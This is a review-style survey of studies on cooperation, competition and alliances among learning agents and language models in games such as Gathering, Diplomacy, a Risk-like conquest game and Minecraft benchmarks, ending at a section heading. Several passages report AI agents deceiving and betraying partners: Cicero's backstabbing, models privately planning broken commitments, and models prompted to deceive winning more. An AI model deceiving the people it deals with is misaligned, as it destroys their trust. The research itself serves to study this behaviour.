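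An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest almost as well as possible without exhausting the apples. Groups went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered and gradually got better at finding apples, which stayed plentiful. The beam brought them no benefit, and they stopped using it. In the second, they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map by the middle of a typical episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

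From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered because the agents learned to fight, using a beam to put rivals in time-out. They first did this when apples were very scarce, and later even when there were plenty. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. Agents in time-out don't eat apples, so fighting reduced the number of harvesters to one the orchard could support. When the researchers disabled the beam, sustainability was considerably lower.

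This solves the problem of overharvesting, but it would be odd to call it cooperation, because no agent learned to hold back for the sake of the others. The level of fighting was also not the best for the group. The average return was highest when seven of the agents did not use the beam. But late in training, agents that used it earned more than agents that did not, however many of the others used it, so every agent had a reason to use it.

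In a second experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam, so it could keep the others out. It learned to guard a small territory and harvest it sustainably, and it earned more than the other eleven, which mostly exhausted the rest of the map. One agent could also gain an advantage when all of them had beams, if walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance each. The first agent to learn to defend a region could then take most of the rewards for a long time. In one case, where apples grew faster in one region than elsewhere, the others never caught up. On maps with more entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no such advantage.

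Exclusion therefore helped conserve the resource but made the outcome less equal. A single score would hide this trade-off, which is a good reason to report all four measures. The result also somewhat resembles what people do. Hertz and colleagues point out that the rules of long-lasting fisheries mostly concern where, when and how to fish, and seldom how much. The two-harvester calculation leaves out where and how. But people who share a fishery can talk, make agreements and appeal to officials, and Perolat's agents could do none of these.

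### What trade adds

Differences between players can give them a common interest in trading. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents could discover this on their own. Their game, Fruit Market, has five apple farmers and five banana farmers. At a tree with ripe fruit, an apple farmer has a 100 per cent chance per step of picking apples but only a 5 per cent chance of picking bananas. It gets a reward of 8 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. These numbers are reversed for banana farmers. An apple farmer who picks bananas therefore waits 20 steps on average at each tree, and would do much better to pick apples and trade them for bananas.

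Trading is itself a mixed-motive game. If an apple farmer trades one apple for one banana, each farmer gains 7. If the apple farmer gets three bananas for one apple, the apple farmer gains 23 and the banana farmer gains 5. Both prefer either deal to no deal, but the apple farmer prefers the second and the banana farmer prefers the first.

The agents learned to trade, and when the researchers changed supply or demand, prices mostly moved as economics textbooks predict. Where fruit was unevenly distributed, prices varied by location, and some agents became merchants who bought fruit where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive.

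The game made trading easier by enforcing exchanges. Agents announced offers such as "one apple for two bananas", and the software carried out the exchange as soon as two compatible offers came within four squares of each other. Neither agent could take the other's fruit and give nothing back. When Johanson and colleagues replaced offers with simpler actions for dropping fruit or giving it away, the agents did not learn to trade sensibly. They also learned to supply themselves more readily than to trade, since trading helps only if the other side has learned it too. Agents have improved greatly since 2022, so these failures are a poor guide to what current ones can do. But the risk of getting nothing back remains in any game where one side has to hand something over first, as when two players in ordinary Minecraft trade by dropping items on the ground.

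### Shared tables and scarce food in Craftax

Two more recent studies looked at shared resources in multi-agent versions of Craftax, a fast imitation of Minecraft. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) extended the simpler version of the game, which has 22 achievements, calling it Multi-Agent Craftax. Al Omari and colleagues extended the full game in a paper also titled *Multi-Agent Craftax*, but named their two environments Craftax-MA and Craftax-Coop. All three environments run quickly on a single graphics processor. Multi-Agent Craftax runs 100 million steps in under an hour, and Craftax-Coop, with three agents, takes 52 minutes for 250 million, slightly less than Craftax-MA takes with four.

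Ye and colleagues trained four agents with independent PPO, rewarded each for its own achievements, and recorded which agent had placed each crafting table. When an agent used a table, another agent had placed it more than 90 per cent of the time. If agents chose at random among tables placed equally often by all four, the figure would be about 75 per cent.

This fits the idea of a table as a public good. A player gets a reward only for the first table it places in an episode, so after that it saves wood by using one that is already there. It is less clear why the figure is so far above 75 per cent. Ye and colleagues suggest that agents may favour others' tables, perhaps unintentionally. Alternatively, an agent that has just spent its wood on a table may go looking for more and come across a different table first. Both explanations fit the counts, and neither requires any intention to help.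 Agents in the shared world had similar total scores to a lone agent, but more often reached some of the harder achievements, such as collecting coal and placing a furnace.

A table is useful even to an agent that pays no attention to whoever built it. Knowledge is a different matter, since an agent has to watch others to learn from them. To test this, Ye and colleagues placed a new agent among fully trained experts. In one condition the learner could see the experts throughout, in another they vanished from its view after 50 steps of each episode, and in a third it never saw them. The experts were still there and still placed tables when they were invisible, so any difference had to come from seeing them. The researchers combined the results into a score for *cultural transmission*:

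½ × (full − solo) / expert + ½ × (half − solo) / expert

The terms are the average numbers of achievements, which were 14.44 for the learner with the experts always visible, 14.68 with them visible for 50 steps, 15.44 when it never saw them, and 15.84 for the expert. The score was therefore −0.056, with a margin of error of 0.083. When the learner was also trained to predict what it would see of other agents, the score was −0.010. Neither result differs meaningfully from zero.

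This is weaker evidence against social learning than it seems, because an agent that never saw an expert came within half an achievement of the expert's score and so had almost nothing to gain by watching one. A shorter training run or a harder game would be a better test. The agents also spent little time within sight of each other. When the researchers rewarded them for staying close, they did, but they achieved less, probably because they explored less and collected fewer resources.

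Ye and colleagues then changed the incentives. In one version, agents received 1 point for attacking another agent and lost 0.5 for being attacked. In the other, they shared all rewards. Agents reached fewer achievements in both. Sharing rewards makes it harder for each agent to tell which actions led to a reward. In the attack version, a successful attack was worth as much as a new achievement, and agents that spend their time fighting will craft less, so the experiment provides little evidence about competition caused by scarcity.

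As Al Omari and colleagues increased the number of agents in Craftax-MA, each with its own rewards, the agents became less likely to collect food, drink, stone and other resources. The researchers attribute this partly to competition for them. They also increased the number of enemies and edible animals in step with the number of agents, so a shortage of animals is unlikely to be the whole explanation. MAPPO, which uses a team-wide critic, earned less than 15 per cent of the maximum 226 points per agent at every group size.

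Together, the two studies suggest that the presence of other agents helps an agent when several can use a resource and hurts when only one can. The comparison is rough because the games and training methods differ.

In Craftax-Coop, only one of the three agents, the forager, can gather food and water, and it has to pass them on to the miner and the warrior. Even after training, most agents died of hunger or thirst. Returns improved noticeably when the researchers added a reward of 0.1 for each unit of food or water an agent gained and a penalty of 0.1 for each unit it lost. The agents had difficulty because the benefit of a meal, or the harm from missing one, came long after the choice that caused it. They were on the same team and had no conflict of interest, so a failure to share food is not enough to show that agents are selfish.

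### Does competition make agents more skilled?

Ye and colleagues contrast their attack experiment with an older claim that competition drives agents to develop more complex behaviour. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) made that claim in *Neural MMO*, for which they built a game modelled on massively multiplayer online role-playing games, in which large numbers of people share one persistent world. Agents receive 1 point for every step they stay alive, and each step uses up one unit of their food and one of their water. Water never runs out, but a forest square gives 5 units of food and is then bare, with a 2.5 per cent chance per step of growing back. Agents can also attack each other, and each point of damage transfers one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker.

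A bare square takes 40 steps on average to recover, so it supplies at most one unit of food every eight steps, and an agent that lives by foraging needs at least eight squares. One agent alone can easily find that many, but a group of 128 needs more than a thousand, and its members have to compete for them. Unlike the apples in the 2017 commons, the food always grows back, even when none is left nearby, so agents that overharvest can go hungry but can't destroy the supply.

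Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds with at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 players. Survival is harder in a crowded world, so comparing average lifetimes across worlds would have been unfair. The researchers instead put agents from two worlds together, and those trained with more players always lived longer. Agents in larger groups also explored more of the map, and populations that learned separately settled in different parts of it.

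The number of separately trained populations rose from one to eight as the number of players increased. The winners had therefore met both more rivals and more varied ones, and the tournaments can't show which mattered. Suarez and colleagues call competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", meaning that it can intensify the challenges a game offers but can't supply them.

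The Craftax results do not clearly contradict this, because they mostly measure something else. Suarez and colleagues tested which agents do better when they meet, whereas the Craftax studies counted what agents achieved in the conditions they had trained in. A skilled agent can achieve little if its rivals are also skilled. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best policy completed 17.09 per cent of its tasks when all 128 agents were copies of it, but 25.21 per cent in a world shared mainly with other entrants' policies, most of them weaker. A fall in achievements in a crowded Craftax world therefore does not show that the agents learned less. A fairer test would put agents trained alone and agents trained in groups in the same world, as Suarez and colleagues did, but neither Craftax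 study reports one.

Other contests give reasons to doubt that competition is enough, because agents that compete against a narrow set of rivals can develop narrow skills. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) turned the game into a general tool for studying, among other things, how agents acquire skills in populations of different sizes. In the 2022 contests, sixteen teams of eight agents shared a map. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that some entries did very well against the organisers' built-in opponents but lost their lead against other entrants. They interpreted this as overfitting, meaning that the agents had learned to beat particular opponents but had learned little that carried over to new ones.

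The 2023 contest also relied on a human-written curriculum. Its basic training set had 1,297 tasks, and easy ones such as eating and drinking came up more often. According to Choe and colleagues, training directly on a hard task, such as equipping high-level items, would not have helped, because the agents could not yet do the easier things it depends on. The agents competed for resources throughout, but they still needed the easier tasks. This is what one would expect if competition magnifies the effect of a curriculum but is not one itself. The 2019 claim holds up if it is narrowed to say that rivals made agents better at surviving among rivals, in a world where the main challenge was to get to the food first.

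Competition was even less effective at getting agents to cooperate. In a later contest in 2022, teams had to survive as long as possible and could trade on a market. The organisers first trained their built-in opponents with general rewards for fighting, gathering and staying out of danger. Liu, Suarez and colleagues (2023) report in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* that these agents cooperated poorly until the organisers added a further reward. Only three entrants won every match against the resulting set of opponents. In the 2023 contest, each agent had its own task and teamwork did not count. Giving away items or gold brought an agent nothing in return, and both winning teams disabled those actions. Agents could still buy and sell on the market.

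## Roles that change during play

Researchers who write that roles change during a game can mean several things, partly because they use the word "role" in different ways. A player's *function* is its job within a team, such as defending. Its *role*, in a narrower sense, is whether it is collaborating or competing with a given co-player. Li and colleagues use "role" for both. They describe Minecraft players as changing roles when they stop helping each other and start competing, but in Rocket League, a form of football played with rocket-powered cars, the roles they list are attacker, receiver and defender.

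### Four kinds of change

Agents can change function while their interests stay the same. In Rocket League, an attacker that loses the ball may drop back to defend while a teammate moves up, and both still want their own team to score. An observer can detect the change by tracking where each car goes and what it does, such as which teammate stays closest to its own goal. Each agent has to notice which jobs its teammates are already doing and take one that is missing. In Craftax-Coop, by contrast, each agent's function is fixed.

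Even when a game's rewards stay the same, a change of situation can turn partners into rivals. This happens regularly in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. As *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) explains, the players start out roughly equal and need allies to get ahead, but only individuals win, so alliances fall apart. Meta's developers said their 2022 Diplomacy program, Cicero, would never intentionally backstab an ally, but *AI Deception* (2023) shows from game transcripts that it betrayed allies once the alliances no longer helped it win.

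An experimenter could detect a change of situation by copying the game at several moments and playing on from each copy many times, with and without the co-player. If the co-player raises an agent's expected return early on and lowers it later, under the same reward function, the situation has changed their relationship. The agent has to anticipate this change and be careful about what it tells its partner before it happens. *EnactToM* (2026), a test of how well agents reason about what others know, found that agents in cooperative tasks usually failed because a useful fact never reached the right partner. In mixed-motive tasks, agents also had to decide whether to share a fact, and some revealed their private goals so early that their partners could block them.

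Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents whose teams and shared rewards changed between episodes. At the start of each episode, the software sorted the agents into random groups and set how much of each other's reward the members of a group would receive. A close ally in one episode could therefore be a stranger in the next. Agents received only unreliable readings of these relationships, some more unreliable than others, so they had to rely partly on how their co-players behaved. An observer with access to the software could read the change directly from the reward function.

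A co-player that is still learning may change its policy and act differently than it did before in an identical situation with identical rewards. These changes are the source of non-stationarity, and they require an agent to keep revising what it has learned about the others. An experimenter can detect such changes by saving copies of the co-player at different points in training and testing every copy in the same situations.

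Several of these changes can happen at once, but an experimenter can partly separate them by freezing all the policies and rewards. If two players still go from helping each other to fighting, the cause must be something that happened during the game.

### Zombies, then a diamond

Suppose two Minecraft players are out at night when zombies attack. Each player kills zombies that would have reached the other. At dawn the surviving zombies burn, and the players notice a single diamond in a nearby cave. Only one of them can have it, so they race for it.

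The rules are the same before and after dawn. Suppose each player gets 1 point for surviving the night and D points for taking the diamond. The same reward function can therefore favour helping other players at night and racing them to the diamond at dawn.

In this example, if the players fight together, they both survive with probability 0.9 and otherwise both die. If one slips away, it survives with probability 0.6 and the other dies. Players who don't know about the diamond should stay and fight, because that gives them a better chance of surviving.

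A player who already knows about the diamond has a different calculation to make. If both survive, each has an even chance of winning the race. If only one survives, it gets the diamond for certain. With a partner who is sure to keep fighting, the expected returns are:

- Stay: 0.9 × (1 + D/2)
- Slip away: 0.6 × (1 + D)

Slipping away is better when D is above 2. If the diamond is worth 1 point, the player should fight alongside its partner until dawn and then race. If it is worth 4, the player should abandon its partner during the fight. The prospect of competition can therefore end cooperation before there is anything to compete for. An observer who looks for the change only when the players reach the diamond may miss it.

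### Behaviour or incentives?

A player's role can be defined by what the player does or by what it has reason to do. The two definitions give the same result in the fight against the zombies, because the players help each other and have reason to, but they give different results in some other cases.

Suppose the two players had never noticed each other, and each killed zombies to save itself, which happened to make the other safer. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, and *Game theory in biology* gives the example of animals that join a flock for their own protection and thereby protect their neighbours. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, do not count such cases as cooperation, because they require that natural selection favour the behaviour at least partly because it benefits the other individual. Under this definition, elephants do not cooperate with dung beetles by producing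 the dung that feeds them. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* notes that another definition requires only that individuals act to achieve a shared goal. Under that definition, whether the players are cooperating depends on whether separately wanting the zombies dead counts as having a shared goal.

For a learning agent, training takes the place of natural selection. An experimenter could retrain the agent beside a co-player that zombies cannot hurt. If the agent still learns to fight the same way, its earlier protection of the co-player was a by-product. The crafting tables that agents in Craftax left for each other would probably turn out to be by-products too.

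A player who helps now in order to betray later is harder to classify, because an observer who sees only its behaviour cannot distinguish it from a collaborator until the betrayal. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes games in which language models wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then acted. When the models broke a commitment, they had usually planned to do so. In some games, more than 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the private plans.

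An agent that plans to deceive other players does not always plan to harm them. In a game called Diners, GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7 per cent of their commitments and Llama agents broke 98.4 per cent. The GPT-5.2 agents chose the expensive meal every time and earned 2.00 points each, which is what players earn when everyone acts selfishly. The Llama agents earned 2.99 on average because they mostly cooperated. They must usually have announced the selfish choice and then made the cooperative one. Counting broken commitments alone would not reveal this difference between the two groups.

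A player can also help one player against another, which makes a single action both collaborative and competitive. Roles therefore have to be defined towards a particular co-player. Such help can even directly leave the helper better off, as in the General Lotto game. Players in this game divide a budget among contests, and whoever puts more into a contest wins it. In one version, two players each face the same adversary over separate sets of contests. If a player brings x units to a set and the adversary brings a larger amount y, the player wins x/(2y) of the set's value on average.

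Suppose the first player has 9 units and its contests are worth 1 point in total. The second player has 1 unit and its contests are worth 4 points in total. The adversary has 20 units and divides them to its own best advantage.

| | Adversary's units against each player | First player wins | Second player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 12 and 8 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| First gives second 1 unit | 10 and 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

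When the first player gives one unit to the second, the second becomes a bigger threat, so the adversary moves two units away from the first player, who gains more from this than it loses by giving. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) proves that transfers which benefit both players exist in a substantial set of games, and that in almost all games some alliance raises the players' combined winnings. Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026), in *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, show that some games allow a gift that is sure to benefit both players even when they know very little about each other's budgets or the adversary's. However, the two players in this model never fight each other, so the model leaves out the main danger of arming a rival, which is that the rival may use the gift against the giver.

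These cases are a reason to define a role by how a player behaves towards a particular co-player during a particular stretch of play, and to record incentives separately. Other players can see and respond to behaviour. Incentives help to predict when it will change, since a player who is helping despite a strong reason to compete may well stop.

### Allies in a game with one winner

An alliance can be worthwhile even if only one player can win and the allies must eventually fight each other. Suppose four equally matched players each have a 1/4 chance of winning, and two of them agree to eliminate the others before fighting each other. If the plan works with probability s, and one ally wins the final fight with probability b, that ally's chance of winning the game is s × b, assuming that it loses if the plan fails. With s at 0.8, the alliance is worthwhile for any b above 0.3125. A player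 should therefore accept an ally that will probably beat it in the final fight, provided that the alliance makes it likely enough to reach that fight.

The mathematicians and economists Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik built the game So Long Sucker around this problem in 1950. Four players place coloured chips on piles and capture them, and the last player left wins. According to *So Long Sucker* (2024), the game was meant to express Nash and Shubik's view that people always look out for themselves. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained agents on a version without bargaining. The agents earned about half of the maximum reward, but the step-by-step reward was for making legal moves quickly, so the result shows that they had learned most of the rules and gives little evidence about alliances.

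Hughes and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2020. They use the term *alliance dilemma* for situations like the one in Matching, where the third player's behaviour puts two would-be allies in a social dilemma. In their main example, a game called Gifting, three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. When the players have given or thrown away all their original chips, whoever holds the most chips wins 1 point, and players who tie share it. Each player gets 1/3 if everyone throws everything away, but if two players exchange chips and the third gets none, the two get 1/2 each.

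A version with one chip each shows why the exchange is fragile. Suppose the third player throws its chip away. The other two then face these payoffs, with the first player's points before the second's:

| | Second gives | Second throws away |
|---|---|---|
| **First gives** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| **First throws away** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Because the players take turns, the one who moves later can accept a chip, throw its own away and win outright. The other has no chips left to retaliate with. With five chips each, players have time to respond to a broken promise, but the same problem arises at the last chip, and players who foresee that have less reason to trust each other earlier.

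When three agents learned Gifting independently, they gave away some chips early in training, while they were acting at random. Their policies later changed and they stopped giving, so every game ended in a three-way draw. The researchers then replaced one agent with a program that copied the actions of one of the other two. The copied agent learned to give the program chips, and the two shared the win. An agent could therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that reliably returned favours, but agents that were all learning did not become such partners for each other.

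Greed caused a similar failure in Odd One Out, where a player wins by choosing differently from both of the others. If one player always makes the same choice, the other two do best by matching it three-quarters of the time, which earns them 3/8 each on average. Instead, both learned never to match it and got nothing.

Hughes and colleagues solved the problem in Gifting by adding contracts. If two agents proposed the same exchange, the software forced both to carry it out. Two agents that could sign contracts learned to shut out a third that could not. In a milder version, an agent that broke a contract lost 1 point. At first, these agents tended to learn never to sign anything, because early in training they broke contracts by accident and were punished. The researchers therefore had to push them into making offers during training. Alliances then formed, although the agents gave each other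 fewer chips than under binding contracts.

Baker studied alliances that had to last without contracts. In a game called Oasis, three agents need food to survive, but there is only enough for two. Two agents can keep the third away, but if one of them is injured, the other may do better for a while by siding with the third when it returns at full health. Agents trained in the ordinary way failed to form teams and died about equally often. After training with the changing relationships described earlier, a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, a sign that the other two had stayed together. Baker tested these agents with purely selfish rewards, so they had a reason to stay together only if it helped them survive.

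In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) tested agents under binding and non-binding agreements. With binding agreements, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. With non-binding agreements, agents that broke deals won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word. But when most agents punished broken agreements, simple deal-breakers won less often than honest agents. A deal-breaker that adapted to the punishment learned to cheat very rarely and kept a slight advantage. Since punishing others also hurts the punisher, agents have some reason to leave it to someone else.

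### Cooperate to Compete

Language models can negotiate in ordinary words and start with a great deal of knowledge about alliances. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a conquest game based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, ten of which form four regions. Each player has a secret objective to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs, so at least two players must have the same objective, while a player with the other objective is a more natural ally. Players see only the territories they own or border, so they also have reason to trade information.

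On each turn, a player can start one private conversation of up to eight messages, but no rule enforces any promise. It can also send up to two troops to an opponent's territory. It cannot use these troops itself, so the only drawback of sending them is that they strengthen a rival.

In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted and formed alliances with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, rebuilt the alliance and accepted Blue's support. On turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won. Yellow's objective was the same throughout, so the situation caused its changes of role. For much of the game, it acted as Blue's collaborator even though it had good reason to compete.

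The study covered 1,136 games and 16,859 negotiations, using six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers restricted one player at a time to find out how much coordination mattered. An ordinary model-based player won 22.2 per cent of games. One that could not negotiate won 12.3 per cent. One told to choose a single partner and keep returning to it won 16.7 per cent, but this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

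O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the freedom to form and break alliances is critical, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that negotiation matters. The player that could not negotiate faced three opponents that still could, so its result measures the disadvantage of being the only silent player. The instruction to keep one partner tests flexibility more directly, but it reduced the average number of opponents a player approached only modestly, from 1.51 to 1.20, so many players had already been approaching only one. The instruction did make players more reliable. The share of promises kept rose from 70.6 to 77.0 per cent, and the share of negotiations involving deception fell from 21.1 to 7.4 per cent.

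The researchers also recruited 40 people from their university, who played 82 games against three models each. They then had models play from the same starting positions.

| | People | Randomly chosen models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that led to a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
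| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Opponents approached per game | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

People bargained harder than the models and rarely promised troops. Their rate of closing deals was 83.5 per cent according to one passage in the paper, still well below the models' rates. People also kept fewer promises than the models did, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

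Hard bargaining cannot fully explain people's success, because Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often while giving away more than it received. Both people and Gemini approached more opponents than the average model did and were more willing to attack players they had negotiated with. This fits the idea that flexibility helps, perhaps better than the single-partner test does, although stronger players may simply be better at both fighting and finding partners.

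Finally, the researchers tried to improve the models by changing their instructions. Players told to propose more self-serving deals won 30.9 per cent of games, as did players told to seek more troops from others. Players told to deceive when necessary won 32.7 per cent, and the share of their negotiations that involved deception rose to 83.0 per cent. The p-values for these gains were between 0.017 and 0.041, which is only moderate evidence because the researchers tested five changes. Each modified player faced opponents with ordinary instructions, and these opponents accepted most of the deals they were offered. The Diplomacy results suggest that deception would be less effective against opponents that remember broken promises and punish them.

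## The case for Minecraft as a testbed

Researchers who study cooperation and competition in Minecraft rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Many real interactions mix cooperation and competition, and the mix changes over time.
2. Minecraft allows both in one world, with the same actions.
3. Researchers can choose the goals, the teams and how scarce resources are.
4. What agents do or learn there is evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

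The first premise is the easiest to accept. For example, two companies may develop a technical standard together and then compete to sell products that use it. Perez-Liebana and colleagues consider general-sum games the most realistic for many applications, and also notoriously hard for learning agents. But this is a reason to study any mixed-motive game, including board games and grid worlds, so the case for Minecraft in particular depends on the other three premises.

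### What the game permits and what experiments reward

In Minecraft, the same action can help or harm another player. Breaking a block can free a trapped partner or let monsters into a rival's shelter. In *PillagerBench*, where teams of language-model agents compete, one ready-made function plants, harvests or destroys crops, and another attacks monsters or players. An experimenter can therefore change whom an agent has reason to help without changing its controls or surroundings. If the agent's behaviour then changes, the new incentives are the likely cause.

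The drawback is that hostile acts are hard to count in Minecraft, because someone has to work out why a player broke each block. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game from 2017, firing the beam had no use except to remove a rival, so every shot could be counted as hostile.

Minecraft permits almost any relationship between players, but each experiment creates incentives for only some of them. Perez-Liebana and colleagues used three Minecraft games in their 2018 MARLÖ contest. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduced MineCollab, a set of cooking, crafting and building tasks for language models. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents killed the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. *Agents in Games* (Y Combinator, 2026) covers experiments that Y Combinator, a start-up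 investor, ran with Olam Labs, which builds multi-agent environments. They include Civ50, a settlement of 50 agents, and Bed Wars, in which each team protects its own bed and tries to destroy the other team's.

| Game | Players | Reward or goal | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mob Chase (2018) | Two or more agents | 1 point for catching an animal, 0.2 for leaving | Mixed-motive |
| Build Battle (2018) | Two teams | 0.2 points gained or lost per block | Mostly separate |
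| Treasure Hunt (2018) | Two teams | Points for treasure and escape, taken from the losers; −1 for a death | Mostly opposed between teams |
| MineCollab (2025) | Two to five agents | Finish a joint task | Shared |
| *PillagerBench* (2025) | Two teams of two | Own score minus the other team's | Opposed between teams |
| Ender Dragon run (2026) | Four agents | Kill the dragon | Shared |
| Civ50 (2026) | 50 agents | "Build a thriving civilization" | Shared, with no score |
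| Bed Wars (2026) | Two teams of ten | Win the match | Opposed between teams |

Only Mob Chase, a version of Pig Chase, gives a pair of players a strong reason both to help each other and to compete. None of these games was designed to turn allies into rivals partway through. The second premise is true of Minecraft, but the best-known experiments have made little use of it. The best evidence on changing alliances comes from smaller games, such as the Risk-like conquest game that O'Neill and colleagues used.

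### Setting the rewards

Small details of the scoring can greatly change the incentives, as the three MARLÖ games show. In Build Battle, two teams race to build a given structure. An agent gains 0.2 points for placing a block correctly or removing a wrong one, and loses 0.2 for placing a block wrongly or removing a correct one. The organisers call the game competitive and collaborative, but neither team's points depend on what the other does unless they get in each other's way, so the competition comes from comparing their totals.

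In Treasure Hunt, each team has collectors, who can pick up treasure, and fighters, who protect them. Every member of a team gains 0.25 points when its collector takes the treasure and 0.5 when the collector reaches the exit, while the other team loses the same amounts. If anyone dies, everyone on that player's team loses 1 point and the game ends. Suppose the collector has the treasure and would die on the way to the exit with probability d. The expected score from going for the exit is then 0.5(1 − d) − d, or 0.5 − 1.5d. If the alternative is to wait safely until time runs out, the collector should go when d is below 1/3. If the rival collector would otherwise get out first, waiting loses 0.5 points, so the collector should go when d is below 2/3, twice the limit without that threat.

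The organisers ranked entries by their total points across all the games, which added another incentive. Suppose only two entries are left, and they meet in Mob Chase. Catching the animal together gives each 1 point and doesn't change the gap between them, but an entry that leaves while the other keeps chasing gains 0.2 points on it. For an entrant who cares only about finishing first, the stag hunt becomes zero-sum. With more entries in the league, a joint catch also gains both entries points on the rest, so cooperating becomes worthwhile again.

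The contest attracted 133 participants, many of whom used standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO. According to Microsoft Research's *Winners announced in multi-agent reinforcement learning challenge*, the winning team, from Bielefeld University, instead used imitation, drawing on recordings of human players catching, attacking and defending. The team's supervisor said the hardest part was coping with changes in the weather, the light and the appearance of the target objects. This is a vision problem, and an agent that can't recognise the animal will fail at Mob Chase even if it has learned to cooperate.

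Experimenters can also control what each agent owns and knows. In MineCollab's building tasks, one agent might have stone and the means to work it while another has wood, so neither can finish the house alone. In a cooking variant called Hell's Kitchen, an agent may have the recipe for its partner's dish. Since the agents succeed or fail together, neither gains by keeping a recipe secret. If the researchers rewarded each agent only for its own dish, an agent could ask for something in return for sharing a recipe.

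Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best of the models White and colleagues tested. It completed 64 per cent of the cooking tasks and 47 per cent of the crafting tasks, and scored 36 per cent on building. Performance fell by up to about 15 per cent when agents had to explain detailed plans to each other. Models have improved a lot since then, so the scores matter little now, but the method is still useful. The researchers varied how much the agents had to tell each other, which let them measure how much communicating lowered performance.

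### One arena, several kinds of game

*PillagerBench* has two games, each lasting two minutes. In Mushroom War, each team's area contains twelve mushroom blocks and twelve slime blocks. A harvested mushroom block yields up to two mushrooms, worth 1 point each, and grows back only while seven or fewer slime blocks remain. The slime keeps reappearing, so the team has to keep clearing it. A team can sabotage its opponents by breaking their mushroom blocks or putting slime in their area.

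In Dash & Dine, the teams farm crops, turn them into food and hand it in for points. More filling food is worth more. Each team can score with only three kinds of food, so it has to commit early. A team can sabotage its opponents by replacing a crop they need with a different one.

The researchers scripted teams with different strategies and played them against each other. In Mushroom War, the team that never sabotaged scored the most points, but one that placed slime won nearly as often. Breaking the opponents' mushrooms was less effective, probably because it took time and the opponents could pick up what fell. In Dash & Dine, a team that grew only sweet berries beat every other scripted team except one, which dug up berry bushes to plant potatoes.

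A team's payoff is its own points minus its opponents', so the game is zero-sum and the teams have no reason to agree to a truce. To make the same arena mixed-motive, an experimenter would need to change only one number. Let each team's reward be its own points minus w times the other team's points. Suppose that sabotage costs the saboteurs 2 points in lost harvesting time and costs their victims 3. Compared with a truce, a team's reward changes as follows:

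| w | Only this team sabotages | Both teams sabotage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −5 | No reason to sabotage |
| 0.8 | +0.4 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | Zero-sum |

In general, if a team loses c points by sabotaging its opponents and they lose a larger amount d, sabotage benefits the team when w is above c/d. A truce benefits both teams when w is below 1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when w is between c/d and 1. The blocks, actions and agents are the same in every row, so an experimenter could study how behaviour changes with w alone. This supports the third premise, although a grid world would allow the same experiment.

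The benchmark's language-model system, TactiCrafter, writes a plan before each episode and revises it using notes on how the opponents played. Running on GPT-4o, it won 46 per cent of episodes against the scripted teams, counting draws as half. GPT-4o with a single prompt per episode won 42 per cent, and agents that acted at random won 15 per cent. A full test consists of 150 episodes, so the gap between 46 and 42 could easily be due to chance. A fifth of the episodes are against a team that does nothing, and if TactiCrafter won all of those, it won only about a third of the rest.

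A version running on o3-mini, a reasoning model, denied its opponents the most points but won the least often, at 36 per cent. It took 25 seconds on average to respond in a 120-second game, which left it less time to harvest. These results therefore do not show that the model was more hostile or less cooperative.

### Four agents and a dragon

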